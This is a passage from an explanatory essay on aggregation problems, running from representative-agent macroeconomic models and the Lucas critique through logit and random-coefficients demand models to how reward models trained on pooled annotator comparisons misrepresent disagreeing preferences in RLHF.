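The economist chooses a parameter $\theta$ so that one agent's choices match this total. That $\theta$ depends on both how individuals behave, $h$, and who they are, $\mu_g$. A new policy can change the wage, as the tax cut did, but it can also change $\mu_g$, for example if more generous benefits lead people to save less. The economist can't learn how $\theta$ will change from data collected under the old policy, however well the fitted agent matches those data.

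This is the Lucas critique, applied to the models that were supposed to answer it. Macroeconomists had replaced regression coefficients with the tastes and technology of a representative agent, which they called "deep" parameters. But the taste parameter of the town's fitted worker moved from 1.9 to 0.4. The economist John Geweke made this point in 1985. *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique* (Chang, Kim and Schorfheide, 2010) quotes him as saying that anyone who evaluates a policy with a model estimated on totals presumes that "the aggregator function is structural with respect to the policy intervention". The aggregator function is the rule that turns individual choices into totals, and "structural" means that the policy doesn't change it. Geweke thought that modellers had treated expectations, Lucas's main concern, carefully but had usually ignored aggregation.

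### Kirman's four criticisms

Kirman set out four criticisms of the representative agent in 1992. A group of people who each maximise a utility function need not act like a single maximiser. Even if it does, the fitted agent may react to a new policy differently from the group. Even if their reactions match, the agent may prefer a situation that everyone in the group thinks is worse, as Jerison's representative consumer did. Finally, when a representative-agent model fails a test against data, economists can't tell which of its assumptions was wrong.

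Kirman illustrated his criticism about policy with two cases in which the researchers had noticed the problem themselves. Geweke had constructed an example in which an economist using a representative agent miscalculates the effects of production subsidies. A subsidy might, for instance, keep high-cost firms in business, so the average firm would then have higher costs than the one the economist fitted.

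The other case, by Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe, concerns margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. Some people had suggested that tighter limits would make share prices less volatile. Kupiec and Sharpe modelled an economy in which the limits change the behaviour of only some investors. A representative investor fitted before the limits take effect has different preferences from one fitted afterwards, so a forecast based on the first is misleading. A model with only one investor is particularly unsuited to studying borrowing limits, because it contains nobody she could borrow from.

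The criticism about testing applies to the permanent income hypothesis, under which people decide how much to spend according to their expected long-run income. Changes in American labour income tend to last, so a single household that follows the hypothesis should change its spending by about as much as its income. Total spending moves much less than that, and many economists took this as evidence against the hypothesis. In 1991 Richard Clarida built a model in which everyone follows the hypothesis and people differ only in age. Workers save part of a lasting pay rise for retirement, so total spending in the model reacts to income about as smoothly as actual spending does. The hypothesis may therefore have been right about individuals, with the mismatch caused by the assumption of a single household.

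Kirman concludes that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial". His examples show that it can mislead, but not how large the errors are in the kind of model that governments and central banks use.

### Forecasting tax changes in a simulated economy

Chang and colleagues measured these errors in a simulated economy, where they knew the right answers. As in the economy that An and colleagues simulated, households share the same tastes, can't insure against bad luck and choose whether to work but not how many hours. Chang and colleagues added a government that taxes wages at 29% and income from capital at 35%, roughly the American rates in 1984, and returns 36% of the revenue as equal payments to all households. They then fitted a single household to the economy's total output, consumption and employment.

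The single household fitted the simulated data very well. With 200 quarters of data, the odds favoured it by about ten billion to one over the usual benchmark, a vector autoregression, which is a flexible statistical model that forecasts each total from the past values of all the totals. On actual American data, the same comparison strongly favours the benchmark. The single household's fit relied partly on letting its tastes fluctuate at random, and these fluctuations accounted for about 38% of the movement in hours worked. Modellers often include such taste shocks and disagree about whether they are real events or signs of a faulty model. Here they came entirely from aggregation, since nobody's tastes in the simulated economy ever change.

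Chang and colleagues then changed the government's policy in the simulated economy and refitted the household. Each simulated household's preferences have an elasticity of 0.4 under every policy. The fitted household's elasticity was 2.1 under the original policy, 1.4 when the tax on wages fell to 22%, and 3.6 when the share of revenue returned as payments rose to 50%. The fitted elasticity changed for the same reason as in the town. The tax cut brought more people into work, so fewer of those still not working were close to taking a job, and the larger payments had the opposite effect. The economy's estimated productivity also changed, because people who move in and out of work are less productive than those who stay employed.

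The table compares forecasts from the household fitted under the original policy with the results when Chang and colleagues simulated the economy under each new policy. All figures are long-run percentage changes, and the forecasts are 90% ranges. The welfare effect is the percentage change in everyone's consumption that would be as good or as bad as the policy.

| New policy | Hours, actual | Hours, forecast | Welfare, actual | Welfare, forecast |
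|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage tax cut to 22% | 6.06 | 2.96 to 3.15 | 4.51 | 6.60 to 6.68 |
| Capital tax raised to 47% | −0.23 | −0.31 to −0.28 | −2.61 | −3.52 to −3.25 |
| Payments raised to 50% of revenue | −5.45 | −3.22 to −3.04 | 5.80 | 3.10 to 3.18 |
| American policy of 1960 | 9.44 | 5.18 to 5.51 | −3.09 | 0.16 to 0.44 |
| American policy of 2004 | −0.21 | −0.21 to −0.20 | 4.07 | 3.75 to 3.79 |

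For the wage tax cut, the larger payments and the return to 1960 policy, the forecast change in hours is at most a little over half the actual change. The forecasts also rank the policies wrongly. They rank the wage tax cut as the best of the five, but the larger payments do more good. They also show a small gain from returning to the 1960 policy, which is actually the most harmful because its smaller payments give people less protection against a run of bad luck. The fitted household has no use for this protection because it experiences only the ups and downs of the whole economy.

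The forecast for the capital tax is closer, though it overstates the falls in output and consumption by roughly a third. A capital tax works mainly by discouraging saving, and one household can represent that fairly well.

The forecast ranges are also far too narrow. They allow for uncertainty about the fitted parameters but assume that the new policy won't change them. When Chang and colleagues allowed for a modest shift in the parameters, the ranges for the wage tax cut and the larger payments widened enough to include the actual effects on consumption and output. The ranges still missed the effects on hours and welfare by a wide margin.

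All these errors are measured against another model. Wealth in that model is less concentrated than in America, with the richest 5% owning about a quarter of it instead of nearly half. The comparison also ignores the years of adjustment after a reform. The size of the errors depends on the assumption that households make an all-or-nothing choice about work. When Chang and colleagues let households choose their hours freely, the fitted elasticity was 0.37, close to the true 0.4, and it barely changed with policy.

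There is some evidence that such parameters also change in real economies. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2007), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, let the parameters of a standard model drift over time and found strong evidence that they did so in US data. Chang and colleagues describe the results as showing that the estimated cost to firms of changing their prices was lower when inflation was high. A model that treats that cost as fixed would therefore mispredict the effects of a change in inflation policy. But the estimates don't show whether the drift comes from aggregation, something else missing from the model, or real changes in how firms set prices.

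### A payment that moved from fathers to mothers

A couple is the smallest group that economists routinely treat as one agent. A British reform in the late 1970s allowed an unusually clean test of this practice. Families had received much of the state's support for children as an income tax reduction, which usually raised the father's take-home pay. The government replaced it with child benefit, a cash payment to the mother.

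In the single-household model, couples pool their income, so moving a payment from one parent to the other has no effect on what the family buys. This holds whatever the household's tastes, so an economist could have fitted the model perfectly to decades of family purchases and still have predicted no change.

Economists compared spending records from before and after the reform. Clothing was especially useful because, unlike food, it was recorded separately for men, women and children. Spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to men's at about the time of the reform. This timing isn't conclusive, since fashions, clothing prices and women's earnings may also have changed in those years. But later research covered many more kinds of spending and found that mothers and children had gained at fathers' expense, while married couples without children showed no similar shift. A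 change in fashion, or anything else that affected all couples, would have changed the childless couples' spending too.

The result fits Browning and Chiappori's collective setting, in which each partner's influence can depend on who brings in the money. Tastes fitted to a household before the reform reflect the old balance of influence. A government that relied on the single-household model would wrongly conclude that it couldn't help children by choosing which parent to pay.

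The reform is better evidence that this assumption is wrong than of how much it distorts other forecasts. Pollak, an economist who studies bargaining within marriage, points out that income other than earnings gets more attention than its importance in family budgets warrants, because it is useful for testing the single-household model. Most families live mainly on wages, and a change in wages also affects how much each partner works.

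### How an interest-rate cut reaches households

A fitted agent can also get the total effect of a policy roughly right for the wrong reasons. Kaplan, Moll and Violante (2018), in *Monetary Policy According to HANK*, examined this possibility for interest rates by dividing the effect of a rate cut on consumption into two parts. The direct effect is how much spending would change if everybody's income stayed the same, mostly because saving pays less. The indirect effect comes from the extra income people earn as spending and employment rise.

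They began with a simple New Keynesian model, a type of model in which prices adjust slowly enough for the central bank to affect output. It has one household, which discounts the future at a rate $\rho$ per quarter. The interest rate $r$ suddenly falls below $\rho$ and then returns to it at a rate $\eta$. If $1/\gamma$ is the household's elasticity of intertemporal substitution, the immediate rise in consumption per unit of the rate cut is

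$$-\frac{d \ln C_0}{d r_0} = \frac{1}{\gamma \eta}\left(\frac{\eta}{\rho+\eta} + \frac{\rho}{\rho+\eta}\right).$$

The first term in the brackets is the direct effect and the second is the indirect one. With $\rho = 0.005$ and $\eta = 0.5$, which are reasonable quarterly values, the direct effect is 99% of the total.

The indirect effect is tiny because the household spends only a fraction $\rho$ of any temporary extra income in a quarter, or about $2.50 out of $500. But when the American government sent tax rebates in 2001 and stimulus payments in 2008, households spent roughly 15 to 25% of the money on nondurable goods within a quarter, or $75 to $125 out of $500.

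Kaplan and colleagues therefore built a heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (HANK) model. Its households have unpredictable incomes and can hold both liquid savings, such as bank deposits, which are easy to spend but earn little, and illiquid savings, such as houses or pensions, which earn more but are costly to access. About 30% of the households have almost no liquid savings, and two thirds of those own illiquid wealth. Households with almost no liquid savings spend most of any extra income quickly and hardly react to interest rates. On average, the model's households spend 16% of a $500 payment within a quarter.

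In this model, the direct effect accounts for only 19% of the rise in consumption over the first year after a rate cut. Higher wages account for 51% and government payments for 32%, while other returns make a small negative contribution. The payments rise because the government pays less interest on its debt and passes the saving on to households. The total response of consumption is almost 50% larger than in comparable one-household models.

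The two models have different implications for a central bank. In the one-household model, it doesn't matter when or to whom the government passes on its interest savings, and a large, brief rate cut has the same effect as a small, lasting one if the rate changes add up to the same amount. In the HANK model, the timing and recipients do matter, and a large, brief cut can raise consumption by more than a small, lasting one. The central bank also has less control over the result, since most of the effect depends on what happens to jobs, wages and the government's budget.

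The division between direct and indirect effects is more reliable than the size of the total effect. When Kaplan and colleagues varied their assumptions, the direct share stayed between 15 and 22%, but the percentage rise in consumption for each percentage-point fall in the interest rate ranged from about 2 to 6.5, depending largely on whether firms' profits went into the illiquid account or to households as cash. *A Further Look at the Propagation of Monetary Policy Shocks in HANK* (Alves, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) also found that the total response can be either stronger or weaker if booms and slumps affect some workers' pay more than others', as they do in the data. Modelling many households therefore does not automatically give better forecasts of totals.

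### When one agent is good enough

Indirect effects can be large without changing the total. Iván Werning showed this in 2015 for a particular economy with many different households, and Kaplan and colleagues explain the logic with just two kinds. Suppose 30 of 100 households spend all their income as it arrives, the other 70 plan ahead, and each household begins by spending 1 unit. After a rate cut, each planner raises her spending by 2%, which adds 1.4 units in total. That spending becomes income. If everyone's income rises by the same percentage, 30% of the 1.4 units goes to the households that spend everything, 30% of what they then spend comes back to them, and so on. The total rise is $1.4/(1-0.3) = 2$ units, or 2%, the same as if all 100 households had been planners. The direct effect's share of the rise has fallen from 99% to 69%, but an economist interested only in the total can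 ignore the difference.

The cancellation requires the extra income to reach everyone in proportion. If the government also gives 30% of its interest savings to the households that spend everything, and its debt equals one quarter's output, the response in Kaplan and colleagues' example rises from 2 to 2.43. Economists have found that these two-agent models often closely match the totals of models with many households. Both kinds of model include households that spend according to their current income and don't react to interest rates, which the single-agent model lacks.

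An older defence comes from Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, who in 1998 simulated an economy in which households differ in wealth and luck and can't insure themselves. They found that the average capital stock was almost enough on its own to forecast the economy's path. The usual explanation is that households with substantial savings all save a similar share of an extra pound, so moving wealth among them changes little. The households that behave differently are poor and own hardly any of the capital. Gorman's condition therefore holds approximately for the households that own most of it.

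Krusell and Smith's finding supports using a few totals to forecast under a given policy, but forecasting under a new tax system also requires the fitted tastes to stay the same. In Chang and colleagues' economy, households can also forecast fairly precisely using only the average capital stock. Yet the single household fitted to that economy needed different tastes after each major change to wage taxes or payments. One total can therefore predict the next even when no household with fixed tastes would produce both.

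Parameters that change with policy don't always lead to bad policy. In an example from *Are DSGE Approximating Models Invariant to Shifts in Policy?* (Cogley and Yagihashi, 2011), a central bank relies on a model that misdescribes how firms set prices. The model's parameters shift when policy does, but its recommendations still work well. A central bank needs to know which policy is better, and a forecast can be somewhat wrong about every option and still rank them correctly. Chang and colleagues' tax forecasts did not rank the tax policies correctly.

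By 2026, at least for interest rates, the debate had moved towards how people form expectations. In *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026) ask how much a model adds when economists already have good evidence about past policy. Studies of past monetary policy surprises show fairly well what a temporary change in interest rates does, but reveal little about long-lasting changes or changes that people expect far in the future. Caravello and colleagues therefore use models only for these changes. They require each model to match the evidence on temporary changes, then compare the models' predictions for long-lasting or distant ones.

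One-household and HANK models largely agreed. Since both had to produce the same response to a temporary change, the extra effects in the HANK model mostly offset one another, much as they do in Werning's economy. Whether firms take full account of the distant future when they set prices made a large difference. Caravello and colleagues found that, in both models, the Federal Reserve could have lowered inflation after the summer of 2021 with little or no short-run loss of output by promising a different path for future interest rates. If firms discount the distant future heavily, such promises have little effect. For two other questions, about reducing postwar economic volatility and about the Great Recession without a lower limit on interest rates, the evidence on temporary changes was nearly enough to give an answer without any model.

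These results don't contradict the tax forecasts. Caravello and colleagues fitted their models to the measured effects of earlier policy changes, while Chang and colleagues fitted theirs to ordinary fluctuations under a single policy. An agent can match ordinary fluctuations for the wrong reasons, as the town's worker did, whereas evidence from a real policy change includes the reactions of everyone it affected. But that evidence helps only with similar policies. Evidence from a temporary rate cut is of little use for predicting the effects of a reform that permanently changes who works or how much people save.

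One agent is often adequate for studying temporary changes in interest rates if the question is about total output or inflation and the economist has evidence from earlier changes. Two agents work better when the government sends households money, because a single agent who plans ahead would save nearly all of it. Economists need many agents to study taxes and benefits that affect who works or how well people can cope with bad luck, and to work out who gains and loses. Even a model with millions of households can't capture how a family responds to child benefit if it treats each household as a single agent.

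## What goes wrong when one logit model is fitted to people with different tastes?

Economists use the logit model to study choices between distinct options, such as which car to buy or how to get to work. The Bradley-Terry formula, which turns annotators' picks into scores, is the logit model for two options. The model makes a strong assumption about how options compete, and a group of people with different tastes usually violates it even if each person satisfies it.

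### The assumption in the logit formula

Suppose a person picks one option from a set $S$, and each option $x$ has a score $r(x)$. In the logit model, the chance that she picks $x$ is

$$P(x \mid S) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{\sum_{y \in S} e^{r(y)}}.$$

If we divide the chance of picking $x$ by the chance of picking $z$, the sum cancels:

$$\frac{P(x \mid S)}{P(z \mid S)} = e^{r(x) - r(z)}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $S$, so the odds between two options are the same whatever else the person could have picked. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

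Stata's manual *Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation* gives an example in which travellers are twice as likely to take a car as to walk. A bus is then introduced and takes a quarter of the trips. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the car's share must fall from two thirds to a half and walking's share from a third to a quarter, because the odds between them must stay at two to one. Those shares may be about right, but they would be wrong if the bus mostly attracted people who used to walk.

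*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the assumption fails. A language model guesses a person's favourite pet, and half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If the answers are "dog" and "cat", each gets half the picks, so the logit model gives them equal scores. If "feline" is added as a third answer, it gets the same score as "cat" because the words mean the same thing, and the logit model predicts that each answer will get a third of the picks. But dog lovers have no reason to change their minds, so "dog" should still get half, and the cat lovers should split between "cat" and "feline".

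Debreu made this objection in 1960, in a review of a book by the psychologist Duncan Luce. Suppose a listener choosing a record picks a Debussy quartet over a Beethoven symphony three times in five, and there are two recordings of the symphony that he likes equally. When all three records are available, the logit formula cuts Debussy's share to three in seven, which makes Beethoven the more likely choice only because there are two recordings of it. Economists usually use buses as the example. Half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the bus company paints half of its buses blue, the logit model predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to the bus.

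The mistake comes from how the model treats personal taste. One can derive the logit formula by assuming that each person picks the option with the highest utility, which is the option's score plus a random term for her own tastes. The model draws this term independently for every option, so a person's liking for "cat" carries no information about her liking for "feline".

The problem can also arise from pooling people who each satisfy IIA. Suppose the dog lovers pick "dog" over "cat" nine times out of ten, and the cat lovers do the reverse, so the group splits evenly. When "feline" becomes available, a dog lover who follows the logit formula picks "dog" 9 times in 11, and a cat lover picks it once in 19. The group now picks "dog" about 44% of the time, and "cat" and "feline" about 28% each. The odds of "dog" over "cat" have risen from 1 to about 1.5 in the group, though they haven't changed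 for anyone in it. If the preferences are firmer, at 99 to 1, the group still picks "dog" 49% of the time.

### What the assumption means for pairs

Annotators usually compare only two answers at a time, so a third answer can't affect their choice. But IIA still restricts how the results of different comparisons fit together. Since the log of the odds is a difference in scores, the odds must multiply:

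$$\frac{P(x \succ z)}{P(z \succ x)} = \frac{P(x \succ y)}{P(y \succ x)} \times \frac{P(y \succ z)}{P(z \succ y)}.$$

In a logit model, if people pick $x$ over $y$ by two to one and $y$ over $z$ by three to one, they must pick $x$ over $z$ by six to one.

The pets example passes this test because all three pairs split evenly. The logit model can therefore fit comparisons of pairs perfectly and still get the three-way choice wrong. The pairs no longer fit if the third answer is "caat", a misspelling, instead of "feline". Suppose people pick "cat" over "caat" 95% of the time, or 19 to 1, while dog lovers pick "dog" over either spelling and cat lovers pick either spelling over "dog". Since "dog" and "cat" split the picks evenly, the formula requires people to pick "dog" over "caat" by 19 to 1 as well, but they actually split evenly. The model fails because it gives each answer a single score,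 so it treats the small difference in spelling, which people agree about, as the same kind of difference as the large one between pets, which they disagree about.

### What plain logit gets wrong about cars

Economists met the same problem when they tried to predict where customers go after a product's price rises. In 1978 Jerry Hausman and David Wise estimated a model of commuting choices that let people's tastes vary, so that similar options could compete more closely. In *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium* (1995), Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes found a way to do this for a whole market when the economist sees only each product's price, features and total sales.

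In a plain logit model of car sales, let $s_j$ be the market share of car $j$, $p_k$ the price of car $k$, and $\alpha$ the strength of buyers' reaction to price. Then

$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial p_k} = \alpha\, s_j s_k .$$

When a BMW becomes more expensive, a single logit model predicts that every other car's sales rise by the same percentage. If a Yugo, a very cheap car, has the same market share as a Mercedes, the model predicts that both gain the same number of buyers from BMW. People who were about to buy a BMW are much more likely to want a Mercedes than a Yugo, but the formula includes no information about the buyers.

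Berry and colleagues replaced the single set of tastes with a distribution. Apart from price and income, the utility that person $i$ gets from car $j$ in their model is

$$u_{ij} = \sum_k (\beta_k + \sigma_k \nu_{ik})\, x_{jk} + \xi_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $x_{jk}$ is the amount of feature $k$ that the car has, such as size or power relative to weight. The average taste for that feature is $\beta_k$, and $\sigma_k$ measures how much people's tastes for it differ. Person $i$'s position within that spread is $\nu_{ik}$, $\xi_j$ is quality that the data don't record, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the logit model's independent random term. Economists call this a random-coefficients model. If every $\sigma_k$ is zero, it reduces to plain logit.

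Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995) fitted a plain logit model and a random-coefficients model to 2,217 observations covering nearly all the cars sold in the United States over twenty years. In the random-coefficients model, a $1,000 rise in the price of a BMW 735i increases sales of the Lexus LS400 by 0.086% and of the Cadillac Seville by 0.068%. The effect on sales of the Nissan Sentra is zero to three decimal places. In plain logit, all three percentages would be the same.

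The models also imply different profits. A company can charge well above cost if its customers have no close alternative, so economists can infer the markup (the price minus the cost of making one more car) from how buyers switch.

| | Plain logit | Random coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Markup on a BMW | $4,630 | $10,975 |
| Markup on a Chevrolet Cavalier | $4,805 | $1,302 |
| Buyers who give up on a new car when their model's price rises | About 90% for every model | Fewer, and more among buyers of cheap cars |

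The average markup was similar in the two models, so checking only the average would not have revealed the problem. But plain logit gave the BMW the lowest markup of all and the Cavalier the highest, because markups in plain logit vary mainly with how many models a company sells, and BMW sold the fewest. The 90% figure also follows from how logit works. In logit, customers who leave a car switch to the other options in proportion to their popularity. Most households don't buy a new car in a given year, so nearly all of these customers end up buying nothing.

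The estimated average taste for fuel economy was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but tastes varied widely among buyers. A 10% improvement in miles per dollar would raise sales of the Sentra by about 10% and slightly lower sales of the least economical cars. Someone who looked only at the average would miss this difference and conclude that buyers don't care about fuel economy.

Nobody observed the true markups, so the second model is preferred partly because its results are more plausible. Its figures also depend on which features the model includes. Across seven versions, the BMW's markup ranged from $7,605 to $13,646, though luxury cars always had much larger markups than small ones. The jump in petrol prices in 1973 provided a better test. Using their estimates, Berry and colleagues predicted the average fuel economy of new cars in 1974 and 1975 almost exactly. Their predictions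 got worse from 1976, because manufacturers began to introduce small, efficient cars and they had assumed that the range of cars wouldn't change.

It is hard to learn from total sales alone how much people's tastes differ. Powerful cars might sell well because everybody mildly likes power or because a few people love it, and these explanations differ mainly in what buyers would choose if their first choice were unavailable. Berry and colleagues had much more trouble separating the average taste from the spread of tastes with one year of data than with several. Later, Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (2004), in *Differentiated Products Demand Systems from a Combination of Micro and Macro Data*, used information on car buyers' second choices and obtained good estimates of substitution.

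### How much variety in tastes the model can describe

In *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, McFadden and Train (2000) studied random-coefficients logit, which they call mixed logit. They proved that, under mild conditions, for any population in which each person picks the option with the highest utility, some mixed logit model matches the choice probabilities as closely as one likes. In the pets example, for instance, a mixture of two logit groups gave "dog" 44% of the picks when preferences were 9 to 1 and 49% when they were 99 to 1, and this share approaches a half as preferences get stronger.

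The theorem guarantees that a good model exists, but McFadden and Train point out that it doesn't specify which distribution of tastes to use or how many terms the model needs. The data may also be insufficient to identify the model. The theorem allows complicated functions of the options' features, so a model limited to a short, fixed list of features may not be flexible enough. In *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, Chang, Narita and Saito (2022) derive the exact condition under which random-coefficients models can approximate every such population, and provide algorithms to measure the error when that condition fails.

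According to Rodrigues (2026), *Consumer Choice over Shopping Baskets*, plain and random-coefficients logit are still more popular than models of continuous demand in studies of competition between products. But he found mixed logit difficult to adapt to a supermarket where customers buy combinations of almost 30,000 goods. A prompt has far more possible answers than the supermarket has goods.

### A representative consumer who likes variety

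A population that follows the logit formula does have a representative consumer. Anderson, de Palma and Thisse (1988), in *A Representative Consumer Theory of the Logit Model*, showed that logit demand also results when one consumer, with no randomness in her choices, maximises a certain utility function. In the simplest case, let $q_j$ be the share of purchases that goes to brand $j$. She maximises

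$$U = \sum_j q_j\, r_j - \sum_j q_j \ln q_j$$

with shares that add up to one. The first sum is the average score of what she buys. The second part, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares, which is zero if she buys only one brand and largest if she divides her purchases equally. At the best shares, $r_j - \ln q_j$ must be the same for every brand, so $q_j$ is proportional to $e^{r_j}$, which is the logit formula.

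This consumer likes variety. Given two brands with equal scores, she buys equal amounts of both and gets 0.69 more utility than she would from either alone. In the population, each person buys one brand and may have no interest in the other. Her taste for variety only represents the disagreement among these people, and none of them has that taste.

Fitting one logit model to everyone also distorts welfare judgements. The representative agent's utility at her best shares is $\ln \sum_j e^{r_j}$. If driving and the red bus both have a score of zero, adding a blue bus with the same score raises her utility from $\ln 2$ to $\ln 3$. An equally popular new railway would raise it by the same amount, even though the blue bus differs from the red one only in colour.

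The same utility function can describe many people who each choose once or one person who chooses many times. Smith and Von Haefen (1997), in *Welfare Measurement and Representative Consumer Theory*, use this to add up one person's visits over a season, treating each visit as an independent choice. But as with the ten annotators' picks, the function can't show whether choices vary because people disagree or because individuals are inconsistent.

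Random-coefficients models can have a representative consumer too. *Discrete-Choice Models and Representative Consumer Theory* (Dubé, Joo and Kim, 2022) proves this for a broad class of models in which each person spends a budget on one brand and can buy any quantity of it. Everyone's expected spending on each brand then rises in proportion to their income, so Gorman's condition holds and the representative is normative as well as positive. If people can only buy whole units, as with cars, total demand no longer meets the conditions for being derived from a utility function, even in plain logit. The welfare result also averages over each person's random tastes. If those tastes are permanent, a price rise hurts a brand's loyal customers most, and the representative's utility doesn't show who they are.

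The last stage of RLHF creates a similar agent. If the starting model gives every answer equally often, the penalty for drifting from it is a constant minus the entropy of the answers. The trained model therefore solves the same problem as the variety-loving consumer, with $\tau$, the strength of the penalty, as the strength of her taste for variety. Her taste reflects how much people disagree, but developers choose $\tau$, so the variety of the model's answers depends on their choice as well as on the annotators.

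### When more people want the answer that loses

Xu and colleagues studied reward models trained on annotators' choices among more than two answers. In their theoretical setup, 60% of people want one type of answer, 40% want another, and nobody cares which answer of their preferred type they get. If annotators always see two answers of the majority's type and one of the minority's, the majority splits its picks evenly, so its two answers get 30% each and the minority's gets 40%. A logit model that matches these shares has to score the minority's answer higher, by $\ln(4/3)$. If annotators had seen one answer of each type, the model would have scored the majority's answer higher, by $\ln(3/2)$.

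More generally, suppose the starting model writes the answers that annotators compare, and a fraction $\zeta$ of its answers are of the majority's type. With $n$ answers in each comparison, Xu and colleagues prove that the reward model favours the minority if the majority's share of the population is below

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^n}{1 - \zeta^n - (1-\zeta)^n}.$$

The majority's type of answer wins only if the majority's share of people exceeds the average share of majority-type answers in the sets that contain both types. With pairs that average is always a half, so the majority wins. With four answers and a starting model that gives the majority's type 80% of the time ($\zeta = 0.8$), it is about 66%, so a 60% majority loses. The better the starting model is at giving most people what they want, the more their picks are split between similar answers. When the majority loses, collecting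 more data makes the reward model's score outweigh the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the trained model gives the minority's type of answer practically every time. Direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, fails in the same way.

Xu and colleagues then tried this with real language models. The prompt was "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", which GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 in more detail. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. The researchers trained one reward model on 800 pairs of answers and another on 800 sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. In both cases the simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. The reward model trained on pairs chose correctly between new answers in about 70% of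 tests. The one trained on sets of four did worse than chance and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

This happens because 70% split among three answers is about 23% each, less than the 30% that the single GPT-3.5 answer received. The published results cover one prompt, one small reward model and simulated annotators, though Xu and colleagues report that other prompts gave similar results. They also chose the lopsided mix of answers to expose the problem. The experiment shows that the failure can occur at a realistic scale, but not how often it occurs in commercial training.

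They suggest that developers could turn each choice from a larger set into several pairs, but warn that this may have its own flaws. In their experiment, where each set had one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, splitting the choices into pairs wouldn't help if annotators named only their favourite. A winning GPT-4 answer would beat one GPT-3.5 answer, while a winning GPT-3.5 answer would beat three from GPT-4, so every 100 sets would produce 70 wins for GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 and 90 the other way. If annotators ranked all four answers, each set would produce three comparisons between the two models, and GPT-4 would win 70% of them.

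Some training methods fail even with pairwise choices. Inclusive learning, which aims to make a language model's answers reflect the range of people's preferences, uses the model's probability of writing an answer as that answer's score. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that has 10 possible phrasings and 40% prefer one that has 100. To match the pairwise choices, each phrasing of the first idea must be 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the second. The first idea gets $15/(15+100)$ of the model's answers, or 13%. Since a long answer has more possible phrasings than a short one, Xu and colleagues expect this method to favour long answers.

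They find that the standard method, a reward model trained on pairs, is safe under their assumptions, and most developers use pairs. But they assume that annotators don't care which answer of their preferred type they get, and the misspelled answer "caat" breaks this condition. If developers collect equal numbers of each of the three comparisons and fit one score to each answer, "cat" scores about 0.66 above "dog", and "caat" about 0.66 below it. The reward model then predicts that 66% of people would pick "cat" over "dog", though they split evenly. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often and $\tau = 0.25$, the trained model answers "cat" about 93% of the time. If the misspelled answer had been "dgo" instead, the trained model would have answered "dog" just as often.

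## What does a reward model trained on pooled comparisons compute?

In the pets example, annotators split evenly between "cat" and "dog", but the reward model scored "cat" higher because annotators also preferred it to a misspelling of "cat". Whenever annotators disagree, a pooled reward model's score for an answer similarly depends on the other answers it was compared with.

Suppose annotators compare three answers to a prompt. 60% of them rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each annotator always picks the answer they rank higher. If developers collect equal numbers of all three comparisons and fit the Bradley-Terry model, B scores about 1.55, A scores 1.24 and C scores 0. The fitted order is B, A, C, which no annotator holds. The model also mispredicts every comparison, and for A and B it gets the majority wrong:

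| Comparison | Annotators | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

If the starting model gives the three answers equally often and $\tau = 0.25$, the trained model answers B about 77% of the time and A about 23%, although most annotators like A best.

### The fitted scores rank answers by wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that if every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count, which is each answer's average share of wins against the others. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so its average is 70%. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, and C averages 20%.

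To see why, let $P(x \succ y)$ be the share of annotators who pick $x$ over $y$. Developers choose the scores $r$ that maximise

$$\sum_{x \neq y} P(x \succ y)\,\log \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $r(x)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{y \neq x} \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) = \sum_{y \neq x} P(x \succ y).$$

The left-hand side is the number of wins the model predicts for $x$ when it is compared with each rival once, and the right-hand side is the actual number. For B, the model predicts 0.58 wins against A and 0.82 against C, which add up to the true total of 1.4. The fitted model therefore matches every answer's total, even when its predictions for the individual comparisons are all wrong.

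Adding $\tfrac12$ to both sides, as if each answer were also compared with itself and tied, turns the left-hand side into $f(r(x))$, where $f(t) = \sum_y \sigma(t - r(y))$, summed over all answers. The function $f$ is the same for every answer and increases with $t$, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

The review *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the matching of totals back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Direct preference optimisation follows the same rule. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method gives the answer with the highest Borda count the largest increase in probability relative to the starting model.

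The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer. A real reward model is a single network that scores every answer to every prompt and is trained on only a few comparisons per prompt, so its ranking may differ from the Borda ranking.

### How a third answer changes the winner

If developers never show annotators answer C, A beats B by 60% to 40% and scores higher by $\ln 1.5$ (about 0.41). Adding C gives B the highest score, even though everyone prefers B to C and nobody's preference between A and B has changed. B gains because it always beats C, while A beats C only 60% of the time. The fitted model still satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but its scores depend on which answers the developers included in the comparisons.

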